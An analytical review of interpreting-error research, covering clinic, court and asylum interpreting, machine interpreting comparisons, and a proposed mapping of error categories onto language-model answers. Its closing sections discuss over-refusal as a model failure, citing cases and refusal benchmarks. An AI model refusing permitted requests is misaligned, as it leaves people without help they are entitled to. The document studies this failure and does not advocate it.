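An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. The interval in the first row is well below 1, so there is strong evidence that professionals made fewer errors. The interval in the second row extends far on both sides of 1. A professional's error could be much less likely to be serious than an ad hoc interpreter's, or more than twice as likely, so the paper is wrong to call this difference significant. The researchers may have checked whether the printed interval included 1, as they would for odds ratios. But the printed values are logarithms, for which 0 means no difference, and the interval includes 0.

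Even if ad hoc interpreters' errors were no worse on average than professionals', patients would still be much less safe with them, because they make more errors. About eight per cent of their 321 errors were serious, which is about 26 in five visits, or about five per visit. Professionals on video made about 1.3 serious errors per visit, and those in person fewer than one. Five visits are too few for a precise estimate, and one very poor interpreter could account for much of the difference.

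The doctors who rated the errors also scored how well each interpreter had conveyed the clinician's meaning, without being told which type of interpreter was present. On a scale from 1 to 5, ad hoc interpreters averaged 1.6 and professionals on video averaged 3.2. The blinding may have been imperfect, since the doctors could easily have learned from a transcript that the interpreter was the patient's daughter.

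Family ties may also explain which errors the ad hoc interpreters made. They accounted for 93 of the 115 cases of answering for a party. Most were the patients' adult children, who could easily believe they knew the answer. Substitutions were about equally common with every type of interpreter. False fluency was, if anything, rarer with ad hoc interpreters, at 3 of 39 cases. A ranking of errors from a clinic that relies on relatives may therefore not suit one that employs professionals.

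### From possible harm to actual harm

All of these ratings describe what an error could have caused. No one checked how many tablets the patient who was told the wrong Tylenol dose took. She may have read the correct dose on the packet, or had too little pain to take the maximum. An error that the raters considered mild could also have made another patient miss an important appointment.

The closest thing to evidence about outcomes is a study of six hospitals that Nápoles and colleagues cite. When something went wrong in the care of patients with limited English, it was more likely to cause physical harm and more likely to result from a communication error than when something went wrong for other patients. This supports the view that language barriers harm patients, but it does not link the harm to particular types of interpreting error, or even show that an interpreter was present.

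*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether interpreters' errors end up in the medical record. AI scribes are programs that listen to a consultation and write the doctor's notes. The researchers wrote scripts for five consultations in English and Spanish containing 20 deliberate interpreter errors, and three medical students acted out the scripts. In August 2025, the researchers played the recordings to two commercial scribes and checked which errors appeared in the notes.

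| Interpreter errors that reached the notes | Scribe A | Scribe B |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Substitutions | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Additions | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Errors in the patient's words | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Errors in the clinician's words | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| All errors | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

The numbers are too small to rank the error types, though omissions again look harmful. Who was speaking made a much bigger difference. When the interpreter misreported the patient, the error nearly always reached the notes. A scribe could have avoided this by using the patient's original Spanish, and scribe A sometimes did. In one case the interpreter left out that a child wheezed, but scribe A still recorded it.

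Errors in interpreting the clinician's words reached the notes less often, but correct notes can hide an error the patient heard. One of the scripted errors was the Tylenol dose from the Californian clinic. The interpreter told the patient to take two tablets every four hours, while both scribes recorded the doctor's original instruction of every six hours. Anyone who later investigated an overdose would find nothing wrong in the record.

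In another consultation, the doctor asked about black stools, which can signal internal bleeding, and about bright red blood. The interpreter asked only about the blood, and the patient said no. Both scribes recorded that the patient had denied having black stools. Rabotin and colleagues counted this as an interpreter error that reached the notes, although one could also call it the scribes' own error. If they had classified such borderline cases the other way, the totals would have been 9 and 11 out of 20.

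This omission is particularly dangerous because it becomes a false "no" in the notes. Another doctor who reads that answer has no reason to ask the question, as they could if it were missing from the notes.

### Errors in how a speaker comes across

An interpreter can also mislead a listener while getting every fact right. Ta, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation inaccuracies in pain communication between Hmong patients and clinicians*, studied recordings of 27 clinic visits in Wisconsin. The patients spoke Hmong, a language of Southeast Asia and southern China, and often described their pain through stories. The researchers identified 93 of these stories. Some were very short, such as one about a back that hurt at night until the patient got up to massage it.

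Patients showed how bad the pain was by speaking louder, drawing out a word or repeating it. The interpreters often summarised the patients' stories, leaving parts out, and often failed to convey this emphasis. As a result, clinicians may have missed chances to show sympathy or address a worry. The researchers inferred this from the conversations and did not measure whether the patients received worse treatment.

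Leaving out part of a story is an ordinary omission. But if a patient groans that her back "huuurts" and the interpreter calmly reports that her back hurts, a coder who compares only the words would mark the rendition as accurate, because no word is missing or wrong. Ta and colleagues therefore also judge a rendition by its effect on the listener.

This kind of error may matter even more in court, where jurors have to decide whether to believe a witness. An interpreter who turns "I, well, I think it was blue" into "It was blue" makes the witness sound more certain. Pausing to search for a word can make a confident witness sound evasive, and shortening "No, sir" to "No" can make a polite one sound curt. Clinical raters would have little reason to call any of these changes serious.

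Susan Berk-Seligson tested such effects on mock jurors, people who listen to testimony and judge it as a jury would. Norton Tooby's *Criminal Defense of Immigrants*, a manual for defence lawyers, quotes the conclusion of her book *The Bilingual Courtroom* (1990) that interpreting errors significantly changed how trustworthy, convincing, intelligent and competent the witness seemed. The manual presents this as evidence that errors influence the outcome of legal proceedings. The quoted finding doesn't establish that, because mock jurors who trust a witness less might still reach the same verdict, particularly if there is other evidence.

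Appeal courts also sort interpreting errors by consequence, but their threshold is high. Norton Tooby lists a 1993 Illinois ruling that minor inconsistencies caused by linguistic misunderstandings do not justify overturning a conviction. In the same year, a Rhode Island court decided that an interpreter's errors had not made a trial fundamentally unfair. Judges in such cases usually work from a written English transcript, where they may notice a wrong date but not a changed tone of voice.

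Credibility can matter even more in an asylum case, because people who flee persecution often have little evidence beyond their own account. Officials may interview an applicant more than once and look for contradictions. Mohammad Shehadeh, a British school student, described the consequences on the Refugee Law Initiative's blog in May 2026, after questioning two immigration practitioners, an interpreter and a professional standards body.

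One practitioner told him of an applicant who gave the same account at two hearings with different interpreters. The account seemed coherent at one hearing and inconsistent at the other, and the official record attributed the inconsistency to the applicant. Four sources cannot show how often this happens, and the practitioners had an interest in defending their clients' credibility. But it is plausible that interpreting errors can make an applicant seem inconsistent, even when no single error is serious.

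A lawyer told Shehadeh about a case in which an interpreter translated the Arabic word *bab* as "gate" when the applicant meant "door", a mistake that prolonged the proceedings. Almost any rater would call that error insignificant in a clinic, but an asylum applicant who seems to mention a gate in one interview and a door in the next may appear to be making up the story.

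## Why human interpreters leave things out and machines distort

Omissions made up about half of the errors in Flores's first study and 65% of those at the Californian clinic. Researchers disagree about why interpreters leave so much out and whether every omission is a mistake. Barik treated almost every omission as a fault. Other researchers attribute omissions to the strain of the work, and some argue that good interpreters omit things on purpose.

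The dispute is also relevant to machine interpreting, the automatic translation of live speech. In two recent comparisons, machines left out much less than human interpreters did, but more of the machines' errors changed the meaning.

### Too little attention to go round

Daniel Gile, an interpreter and researcher in France, explains many omissions by overload. His effort model divides simultaneous interpreting into three tasks that compete for attention: listening, holding words in short-term memory, and speaking. Coordinating the three takes attention too. Gile (1999), in *Testing the Effort Models' tightrope hypothesis in simultaneous interpreting*, writes the total demand as a sum:

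total = listening + memory + speaking + coordination

The total demand may not equal the sum of the individual demands, since the tasks may share some mental resources. Gile assumes only that every task requires some attention and that the total demand is at least as large as that of any two tasks combined. When the demand exceeds the attention available, the interpreter makes errors.

According to Gile's tightrope hypothesis, interpreters work near the limit of their mental capacity most of the time, so a small extra demand can push them over it. The error may come later than its cause. An interpreter who concentrates on a long name, such as "Pacific Islands Development Commission", might get the name right and then miss the easy sentence after it.

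To test the hypothesis, Gile asked ten professionals to interpret 100 seconds of a press conference from English into French, and then to do it again straight away. The speaker, Kodak's new chief executive George Fisher, used only one technical term, which Gile translated for the interpreters beforehand. Gile counted only flagrant errors, and at least two other interpreters confirmed each one.

Of the 17 phrases that caused trouble, 8 did so for only one or two interpreters each. If those phrases had been hard in themselves, most of the interpreters should have got them wrong. On the second attempt, six of the nine interpreters with usable recordings made a mistake in a phrase they had translated correctly the first time. They had evidently understood the phrase and knew how to say it in French, so Gile concludes that they probably ran short of attention.

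### Leaving things out on purpose

The translation scholar Anthony Pym drew a different conclusion from Gile's data. In *On omission in simultaneous interpreting*, Pym (2008) sorts omissions by how much they endanger the purpose of the speech. He argues that low-risk omissions occur at a fairly steady rate, almost regardless of what the speaker is saying. When interpreters interpret the same speech a second time, they make about as many low-risk omissions, but in different places, and they tend to repair the high-risk ones. Pym infers that interpreters try hard to include everything only where an omission would matter.

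Gile's published table of every error supports Pym only in part. The nine interpreters corrected 30 of the 52 errors that Gile could check, repeated 22 and made 11 new ones. Omissions of "let's concentrate on that", a phrase listeners hardly need, fit Pym's account well. Two interpreters left it out the first time and four the second, but only one left it out both times. Serious mistakes also tended to be corrected the second time. Three of the nine turned "the imaging side of Kodak" into Kodak's image, and all three corrected this.

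The omission of "highest resolution" fits Pym's account less well. High resolution was one of the two advantages Fisher claimed for film, yet six of the nine interpreters left it out, and four of them did so again. Pym's account can still explain this if the detail was unimportant at a general press conference. But someone would have to judge its importance without knowing what the interpreters had dropped, because otherwise the account would fit any result.

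Korpal looked for deliberate omission by filling two short speeches with repetitions, digressions and remarks such as "Ok, I forgot what I was talking about". Eleven trainees and six professionals interpreted the speeches from English into Polish, one delivered at 130 words a minute and the other at nearly 180. If overload were the only cause of omissions, the interpreters should have left out little at the slower speed. But trainees left out an average of 8.1 of the 19 passages Korpal scored in each speech, and professionals left out 7.0.

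At the higher speed, these averages rose to 10.4 and 9.0, so overload probably played a part as well. The rise among professionals could easily be due to chance, because there were only six of them. Korpal also asked the interpreters to rate why they had left things out, from 1 (entirely because of overload) to 7 (entirely on purpose). Trainees averaged 4.1 and professionals 4.3, both close to the middle. Korpal had expected professionals to be more selective than trainees, but found no significant difference.

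Even the slower speed may have been demanding. Díaz-Galaz and López Portuguez (2016), in *La omisión en interpretación simultánea*, give 100 to 120 words a minute as a suitable speed for interpreting. They also describe a 1995 experiment in which professional interpreters condensed speeches in both easy and difficult conditions. The interpreters left out only redundant or irrelevant material in easy conditions, but lost relevant material too in difficult ones. This suggests that Gile and Pym are both right, but about different omissions.

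Interpreters tend to describe omission as deliberate. In *An Unavoidable Error or an Intentional Strategy?*, Tayebi (2025) surveyed 42 professionals, and 76% considered it intentional condensation, not a mistake. But the questionnaire ended early for anyone who denied omitting things or was unaware of doing it. This probably removed many people who omit by accident, so the true share may be lower.

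Judging whether an omission lost information is easier than judging why the interpreter made it. For *MockConf* (Javorský, Bojar and Yvon, 2025), professional translators labelled seven hours of simultaneous interpreting by students. Omissions that lost facts covered about 13% of the source and other omissions about 5%, so most of what these students left out was information. The labels are uncertain, though, because when two translators labelled the same recording, their agreement on the source had a kappa of only 0.41.

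### Five machines and 26 people

Human interpreters have limited attention and some freedom to choose what to drop. Most commercial machine interpreting systems first turn the speech into text and then translate the text. They do not tire, and they normally translate whatever the first stage produces.

*Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) compared five such products with 14 professional interpreters and 12 advanced students, all working from English into Chinese. The products came from Tencent, Microsoft, Youdao, iFlyrec and Doubao. Ding tested the versions available in February 2026 and calls them Systems A to E without revealing which is which.

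Everyone interpreted two recordings. One was a prepared speech about AI that Rishi Sunak gave in 2023 as British prime minister. The other was an unscripted interview from January 2026 with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Ding slowed both recordings by 10% and used two consecutive parts of each.

Two experienced interpreters, one of them Ding, divided each part into about 25 key messages. They marked an error as major if it distorted, contradicted or left out a key message, and as minor if it only made the rendition less precise. The final score adds up the errors, counting each major one as five minor ones, so a lower score is better.

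| | Speech, part 1 | Speech, part 2 | Interview, part 1 | Interview, part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals' average score | 11.1 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 9.1 |
| Students' average score | 19.3 | 16.6 | 11.8 | 15.7 |
| System B's score | 7.0 | 7.0 | 14.4 | 17.4 |
| People who did worse than System B | 22 of 26 | 21 of 26 | 3 of 26 | 6 of 26 |
| People who did worse than System E | 19 of 26 | 16 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 10 of 26 |
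| People who did worse than System C | 18 of 26 | 9 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 4 of 26 |
| People who did worse than System A or D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

System B, the best system on the speech, outscored 10 of the 14 professionals on the first part of the speech and 9 on the second, but only one on each part of the interview. Systems A and D did worse than every person on every part, so the choice of system mattered at least as much as the choice between a person and a machine.

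The reversal came from the people as well as the machines. System B's score roughly doubled from the speech to the interview, while both groups of people made fewer errors. Prepared speeches are usually denser than conversation, and the interpreters learned the topic only on arrival. Gile cites research in which interpreters did better when they had the manuscript of a speech. The people might have beaten System B more often if they had had Sunak's text.

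For each part, half of the people could see an automatic English transcript while they interpreted. This seems to have helped on the first part of the speech, where System B outscored all 13 people without a transcript but only 9 of the 13 with one. With or without transcripts, people did much better against the machines on the interview than on the speech.

It is unclear how much of the contrast comes from whether the speech was prepared or spontaneous, because Ding used only one recording of each kind. The recordings also differed in speaker, speed (140 words a minute for the speech and 170 for the interview) and number of people talking. Both main speakers were native English speakers with standard accents, which probably made the task easier for the machines than it would be in many real meetings.

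The machines also did worse on the quality of their Chinese than on meaning. On each part of the speech, the best system scored higher for its Chinese than 11 of the 26 people. On the interview, no system scored higher for its Chinese than any of the people, partly because most systems translated the speaker's hesitations and repetitions instead of removing them. Ding did not score voice, delivery or delay.

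### Similar scores from different errors

For the second part of the speech, Ding compared the types of error made by System B with those made by the eight people with the best scores. For the first part of the interview, Ding compared the three best systems in the same way with the four people whose scores were closest to theirs.

| Average per rendition | Speech: System B | Speech: eight best people | Interview: three best systems | Interview: four people with similar scores |
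|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 7.0 | 6.0 | 15.0 | 14.6 |
| Major meaning errors | 4 | 1.2 | 11.0 | 5.75 |
| Major omissions | 1 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 5.50 |
| Minor changes of meaning | 9 | 2.4 | 7.67 | 4.0 |
| Minor omissions | 0 | 5.9 | 0.67 | 10.50 |

The human interpreters of the speech also dropped an average of 4.5 items from lists, while System B dropped none. In one passage, Sunak predicted that AI would bring growth, jobs and change for the better. The interpreters often left out one or more of the three, while the strongest systems generally kept them all.

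The four people in the interview comparison were among the weakest of the 26. The four best people scored between 1.6 and 4.4, far ahead of any machine. The table therefore shows how the best machines differed from struggling interpreters, not from good ones.

Stronger interpreters also left out less than weaker ones. On the speech, the eight best averaged 1.5 major omissions and 10.4 minor ones, including list items, while the eight worst averaged 9.0 and 19.3. Ding takes this as a sign that stronger interpreters sacrifice details to protect the main message, which would support Pym.

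However, part of this result was guaranteed because Ding ranked people by a score that counts a major omission five times as much as a minor one. Anyone with many major omissions would have ended up near the bottom. Better evidence comes from an earlier study that Ding cites, in which Liu, Schallert and Carroll (2004) found that professionals outperformed students partly because they were better at selecting the more important ideas, though their general working memory was no better.

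Ding and a second rater scored the machines' Chinese output from anonymous transcripts mixed with transcripts of human interpreting, to judge people and machines by the same standard. They could probably still recognise some machine output, especially from the interview, and if they marked it more strictly, that would have widened the gap between people and machines. They also knew some of the interpreters, and they checked their agreement on only five renditions before scoring the rest together.

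### Misheard words and missed context

An interpreter who is unsure of a word can leave it out or choose something more general. When the systems misheard a word, they usually translated the wrong word. Sunak mentioned "raw computing power", which one system transcribed as "rule computing power" and System B as "real computing power", and both translated the error into Chinese. An interpreter who missed "raw" could have said "computing power", which would have been a minor omission at worst.

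After the first round of scoring, Ding and the other rater compared each major machine error with the English transcript the system had displayed. If the Chinese reproduced a mistake in the transcript, they attributed the error to speech recognition. On the second part of the speech, they attributed 4 of System B's 5 major errors (80%) to speech recognition. Across the five systems, the share ranged from 62.5% to 87.9%.

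On the interview, speech recognition caused only 2 of System B's 11 major errors (18.2%). Nine had other causes, compared with one on the speech. Better speech recognition could have prevented most of System B's major errors on the speech, but few on the interview. It would have helped the weaker systems on both, since recognition mistakes caused 94.4% of System D's major errors on the interview and 83.3% of System A's.

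These percentages are based on small numbers, and each system interpreted each part only once. Ding also could not examine how the products work internally. A system might translate directly from the sound and display a transcript separately, so a mistake in the transcript may not have caused the mistake in the Chinese.

The systems made some errors even when they had recognised the words correctly. When Amodei said of the improvement in AI models that "that march has just been constant", four of the five systems translated "march" as the month, which none of the human interpreters did. In another exchange, Amodei thanked the interviewer for having him, and the interviewer replied "Not at all". System B merged the two remarks into a sentence thanking someone for not making him attend in person. None of the systems marked the change of speaker in its output.

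Mishearing and missing context can also combine. Amodei described some "engineering leads" who no longer wrote code. System E transcribed "leads" as "leaks", then produced a Chinese translation with a question about who was responsible for an information leak. A person might also mishear the word, but would probably notice that a leak made no sense before a remark about writing code.

### What a raw error count hides

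Two other comparisons counted errors without weighting them and reached opposite results. Ioannidis (2026), in *Simultaneous Interpreting and AI Text-Mediated Output*, found that people made more errors than the machine. Korybski, Figiel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimenting with Machine Interpreting in the PL-EN Language Pair*, found that the machines made far more errors than people.

Ioannidis used three English speeches from the European Parliament, about 17 minutes in all, and the official Greek interpretation. For the machine version, he ran automatic transcripts of the speeches through DeepL, a text translation program. DeepL did not have to work in real time, so it had a large advantage over the interpreters.

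| Type of error | Human interpreting | DeepL |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 31 | 0 |
| Mistranslations and changes of meaning | 8 | 10 |
| Wrong terms | 2 | 5 |
| Poor connections between ideas | 7 | 2 |
| Unsuitable tone or form of address | 0 | 11 |
| Total | 49 | 28 |
| Major errors | 4 | 3 |

DeepL's error total is clearly lower than the human one, but the numbers of major errors are almost equal. Without omissions, the human total falls to 18 while DeepL's stays at 28. The ranking therefore depends on whether an omitted phrase should count as much as a wrong one.

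Most of the major human errors were omissions that lost information. Of DeepL's three major errors, one was a wrong term and two concerned the speaker's tone or stance. The transcription program misheard the abbreviation for the Court of Justice of the European Union, and DeepL turned it into a "General Audit Office". DeepL also translated "rule of law" as "good governance", which changed the legal argument. People made such mistakes too, as when one interpreter turned an economic footprint into an environmental one.

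The two zeros in the table depend partly on how Ioannidis classified errors. DeepL dropped "dizzying" from a politician's "dizzying array" of violations, but Ioannidis counted this as a weakening of meaning, not an omission. He also treated the interpreters' changes of tone as deliberate adaptations. When a speaker thanked the European Commission for being present, the interpreter thanked it for being there "at least". Ioannidis praises this for sharpening the speaker's implied criticism of another institution, but a coder using the clinical categories might call it an addition. He coded the errors alone, so nobody knows how often a second coder would have agreed with him.

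Korybski and colleagues tested live systems at a simulated conference at the University of Warsaw in June 2025. The event consisted of a lecture on Japan and questions from an audience of interpreting students. Two interpreters accredited by the European Union, two students and two commercial systems all worked between Polish and English at the same time. The researchers counted errors in Barik's categories of omission, addition and substitution, along with grammatical errors. In three samples totalling 2,073 words, the accredited interpreters made 11 errors, the students 27 and the two systems 53 and 51.

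The paper describes a higher proportion of the machines' errors as major, but its published counts do not separate errors by type or severity. Some of the errors it gives as examples are severe. When the lecturer started a quotation wrongly, apologised and began again with "The Pacific is our ocean", one system produced the Polish for "America is sorry" and told listeners to go around the Pacific. The other system reduced the whole sentence to the single word "one". Machines can therefore leave out a great deal, although the best systems in Ding's study rarely did.

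The accredited interpreters removed the false start and gave a clean sentence. Korybski and colleagues call such an improvement an "effective edition", and found that people made ten for every one the machines made. A strict word-by-word count would have recorded the missing false start as an omission.

The two studies' error rates also differ too much to measure the same thing. The interpreters in Warsaw made 5.3 errors per 1,000 source words, against 22.8 in the European Parliament, although both groups were qualified to work for European institutions. The parliamentary speeches were probably harder, but the Warsaw team also used what it calls a relatively quick way of spotting errors and may have ignored small omissions that Ioannidis counted.

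An unweighted count would also have changed the comparison in Ding's study. On the second part of the speech, System B's score of 7.0 came from 5 major and 10 minor errors, 15 in all. The eight best interpreters averaged 15.5 errors, counting only dropped list items and the four categories in the table. By number of errors, System B would look slightly better than these interpreters, although it made more major errors than they did on average.

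Ding's weighted score corrects for this, but it still adds omissions and distortions together. Ding argues that they carry different risks, because an omission leaves listeners with less information while a distortion can give them wrong information without warning. This is plausible, but Ding did not test what listeners understood. Listeners usually get no warning of omissions either, and omissions can also misinform them, as when the unasked question about black stools became a false "no" in the patient's notes.

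## Can categories made for interpreters describe a model's answers?

Researchers who test machine interpreting can check every error against a recording of the speaker. A chatbot's direct answer has no such original, so interpreters' error categories can describe its mistakes only if there is something else to check it against. The argument for using them has five steps:

1. An interpreting error is a difference between a rendition and its source.
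2. The categories name kinds of difference, such as something missing, extra or replaced.
3. They can therefore describe any text that ought to match something else.
4. A language model's answer ought to match something, such as a text, the facts or its developer's rules.
5. So the categories can describe a language model's errors.

The weak point is step 4. It holds for translations, needs extra assumptions for ordinary answers and mostly fails for refusals.

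### When the model works from a text

When a model translates or summarises, the source is the text the user supplies. Researchers already use Barik's three basic categories to classify errors in this kind of work. *Shortcomings of LLMs for Low-Resource Translation* (2024) sorts the errors of two older OpenAI models into additions, omissions, substitutions, and errors of grammar, coherence and style. Substitutions made up 278 of the 440 errors it lists for GPT-4o.

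Researchers have to decide what counts as part of a text, even when it is written. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examines English translations by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. These scriptures often abbreviate passages that repeat. A model that keeps the abbreviation follows the text but leaves the reader without the full passage. Among translations that the researchers had flagged as unusual, counting kept abbreviations as errors raised the share with minor errors from 9.1% to 14.0%. The share with major errors hardly changed, rising from 13.1% to 14.0%.

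Summaries are harder, because a summary is supposed to leave things out. If every missing sentence counted as an omission, the shortest summary would nearly always look the worst. Ding's method for speeches would work better, because it counts an omission as major only if a key message is lost. A summary of a hospital letter can then drop the name of the ward, but not the instruction to stop taking a drug.

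### When the model answers a question

Either the same model's answer in English or the facts can serve as the source to compare a direct answer with. The English answer is convenient because a bilingual reader can compare the two answers without being a doctor or a lawyer.

Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* describes such a comparison. The organisation provides translators for refugees, and in 2025 its linguists worked with Taraaz, a non-profit that studies technology and human rights. Eight linguists made 655 evaluations of answers by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small to questions that refugees ask. They rated the answers in English and in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto or Sorani Kurdish. Newer models have replaced all three, so the examples are more useful for testing the categories than for judging today's chatbots.

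In one scenario, a person with chest pain, night sweats and weight loss, which can be signs of tuberculosis, could not see a doctor because they were undocumented. In English, Gemini sometimes refused to list herbal remedies, pointed out how serious the symptoms were and advised professional care. In the other languages, it listed remedies every time. If such an answer also lacks the advice to seek care, a coder who treats the English answer as the source would record an omission.

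A model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose 60% of a model's English answers contain a warning. If a researcher took one English answer as the source and checked another against it, the warning would be in the first and missing from the second in 24% of pairs (0.6 × 0.4). Comparing one English answer with one Pashto answer would mix this variation with any effect of language. Researchers therefore need several answers in each language, and should compare how often the warning appears.

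The English answer can also be wrong. In another of Respond Crisis Translation's examples, a Farsi answer about a political refugee advised contacting the Iranian embassy, which could expose the refugee to the government they had fled. If the English answer gave the same advice, comparing the two would reveal no error. The comparison would also penalise a Farsi answer that was better than the English one.

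Using the facts as the source avoids this problem, but any answer leaves out almost every fact, so "omission" means nothing until someone decides what a good answer needs. For the patient with chest pain, a doctor might require the answer to say that the symptoms could be serious, that the patient needs a test, and where an undocumented person can get one. The doctor should list these requirements before seeing any answers, since otherwise the English answer may become the standard again without anyone noticing.

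Checking facts is also slow. The documentation for Taraaz's *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* (2025), the dataset from the refugee study, warns that the linguists could search the web but did not always fully verify the organisations and laws named in the answers. Some of the dataset's columns may therefore be unreliable.

A model's answers can correctly differ between languages, just as an interpreter is right to replace an idiom. Fantinuoli (2026), in *Bridging the Usability Gap*, argues that a departure from a speaker's words is not necessarily an error. A model might also reasonably adapt local facts, giving 911 as the emergency number in English and 112 in Polish.

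A user's language doesn't reliably show where they live or what they have to fear. A Polish speaker in Chicago needs to call 911. Contacting the Iranian embassy is sensible advice for an Iranian tourist who has lost a passport, but it could endanger someone who fears the Iranian government. A test can remove much of this ambiguity by stating the user's country and circumstances in every version of the prompt. If the answers still differ on laws or phone numbers, the difference is probably an error. Someone who knows the culture still needs to judge differences in custom, such as how bluntly to discuss a fatal illness.

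Pym (2025), in *Risk management in translation*, makes a more basic objection, criticising Gile for assuming that a text has mostly one meaning, against which anyone can measure a rendition. Pym holds that every text is open to interpretation, and would judge a rendition by whether it helps the people involved to cooperate. This matters a great deal for a diplomatic statement or an apology, but much less for an instruction to take two tablets every six hours, where patient and doctor can cooperate only if the number is right. The categories are therefore more reliable for judging doses, dates and warnings than for judging tone.

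### A proposed mapping

No published study appears to have applied interpreters' error categories to refusals or other safety behaviour. Taraaz's dataset rates refusals, but as one of its own six dimensions, which include factual accuracy and tone. Rabotin and colleagues used interpreters' error types with AI, but only to test whether AI scribes would repeat errors a person had made. The mapping below is therefore a proposal that nobody has tested as a whole.

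| Interpreting category | What an interpreter did | Proposed counterpart in a model | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Skipped a question about drug allergies | Drops a warning | The text, or a list of what the answer needs |
| Addition | Said that a cream for a facial rash must go on the whole body | Invents a fact, such as a clinic that does not exist | The text or the facts |
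| Substitution | Changed "every 6 hours" to "every 4 hours" | Changes a dose | The text or the facts |
| Editorializing | Remarked that a patient's account "doesn't make sense for diabetes" | Puts an opinion into a translation as if the user's text contained it | The text |
| False fluency | Gave a blood pressure of 100 over 60 as 100 over 610 | Uses a wrong or non-existent word in a fluent sentence | The text and normal usage |
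| Answering for a party | Answered the clinician's question without asking the patient | Replies to a text instead of translating it | The text and the user's request |
| No clear counterpart | | Over-refusal | The developer's policy |
| No clear counterpart | | Harmful compliance | The developer's policy |

A model can editorialize or answer for a party only when it is speaking for someone else. If a user pastes in a landlord's message asking "Can you pay by Friday?" and requests a translation, a model that writes "Yes, I can" has answered for the user. If the user asks the model what it thinks of the landlord and it gives an opinion, it has made neither error.

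False fluency needs a narrow definition. In major languages, nearly everything a model writes is fluent, so a loose definition would cover nearly every mistake. Briva-Iglesias (2026), in *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*, warns that fluent output is not the same as clinically safe communication. That is a good reason to check fluent text for errors, but only errors in the wording itself should count as false fluency. If a model invents a clinic in perfect Spanish, for example, the error should be classified as an addition.

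The clinical categories also have no place for gibberish, which human interpreters rarely produce. A Kurdish linguist in the refugee study described some answers as complete nonsense. Ding had the same problem with machine interpreting and had to add a seventh, lowest band to a six-band scale of language quality, because its designers had not expected largely unintelligible renditions. A scheme for language models needs a similar category for unusable output.

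Another objection is that people and machines make errors for different reasons. An overloaded interpreter runs short of attention, while a model may drop a warning because its training data contained few examples of that warning in Pashto.

This objection does not affect categories that describe only what happened, because the patient misses the same warning whatever the cause. It does rule out Barik's subtypes that depend on the cause, such as the delay omission, which does not apply to a model that receives the whole question at once. Remedies for interpreters' errors, such as a break every 30 minutes, would not help a chatbot either. The finding that 6% of omissions at the Californian clinic were serious also cannot be used to estimate what share of a model's omissions would be.

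### Why refusals do not fit

When a model refuses a request, the only thing that could serve as the source is the developer's stated policy, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company intends its models to behave. But a speaker's sentence determines most of what an interpreter should say, while thousands of different answers can comply with the same policy. Over-refusal could be called an addition, because the policy did not require a refusal, and harmful compliance an omission, because a required refusal is missing, but this would only give the two errors new names.

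Interpreters' error categories fit harmful compliance worst. Accurate instructions for making a poison may contain no omission, addition or substitution, and they are dangerous because they are accurate. If the model got a quantity wrong, a coder would record an error, but the answer would probably do less harm.

Policies are also less definite than sentences. Under OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, models should use good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. In those situations, two reasonable people could read the policy and disagree about whether the model should refuse. A policy can also exist in more than one language. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* describes English and Farsi rules for guardrails, which are programs that screen a model's answers. If the two versions differ in meaning,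 a refusal could be right under only one of them.

Some refusals do involve a text. For example, a model might refuse to translate a threatening letter for a woman who cannot read the language it is written in. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an early 2025 version of OpenAI's policy tells models to comply with requests to transform restricted or sensitive content, except sexual content involving minors. The rule probably still applies, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the latest version similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice.

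If a model refuses to translate the letter, the woman knows this and can ask someone else. She may never learn that she is in danger if the model translates the letter but leaves out the threat without telling her. Only this second failure resembles an interpreter's omission. Counting both as "missing content" would make the refusal look worse because it leaves out more of the letter, even though it is probably safer.

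Interpreters sometimes stop interpreting too, but rarely for the reason a model refuses. They may stop to ask what a speaker meant, which Nápoles and colleagues count as accurate interpreting. Fantinuoli notes that interpreters can signal doubt or admit to mishearing, while current machine interpreting systems usually give the most likely version without signalling uncertainty. A chatbot, by contrast, can ask whether someone who wants to know the lethal dose of a drug is worried about a child who has swallowed some. That question doesn't fit well into either category if answers can only be scored as "helped" or "refused".

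An interpreter may also withdraw, perhaps because the defendant is a cousin or speaks an unfamiliar dialect. That interpreter is unsuited to the job no matter who is speaking or what they say. A model that declines to answer a question because it is in Igbo is doing something similar, but refusing to explain how to build a bomb is different because the model is able to answer.

In a 2003 study by Flores and colleagues, an interpreter told a mother not to answer personal questions. This may be the nearest human example of over-refusal, because the interpreter blocked a legitimate exchange, as an over-cautious model does. But the clinician's question was on the recording, so the researchers could see what the interpreter had blocked. Pym argues that interpreters in community settings should sometimes intervene, particularly to protect vulnerable people. To judge such an intervention, researchers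 must decide whether the interpreter had a good enough reason, and they cannot do that by comparing the source with the rendition.

Refusals therefore need their own categories, which some researchers are already developing. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) separates genuine refusals from "language deflection", where a model declines because of the language, and from failures to produce a usable answer. In Igbo and Swahili, only 17.9% of the answers that had seemed harmless were genuine refusals. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) likewise uses a third class for Somali answers that are neither safe refusals nor harmful.

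A single answer can also belong to more than one class. For *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three people reviewed 500 answers that an automated judge had labelled as refusals and found that 27.2% contained a substantive answer. A coder could split such an answer in two, judging the refusal against the developer's policy and checking the rest for omissions, additions and substitutions.

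## Faithfulness across languages

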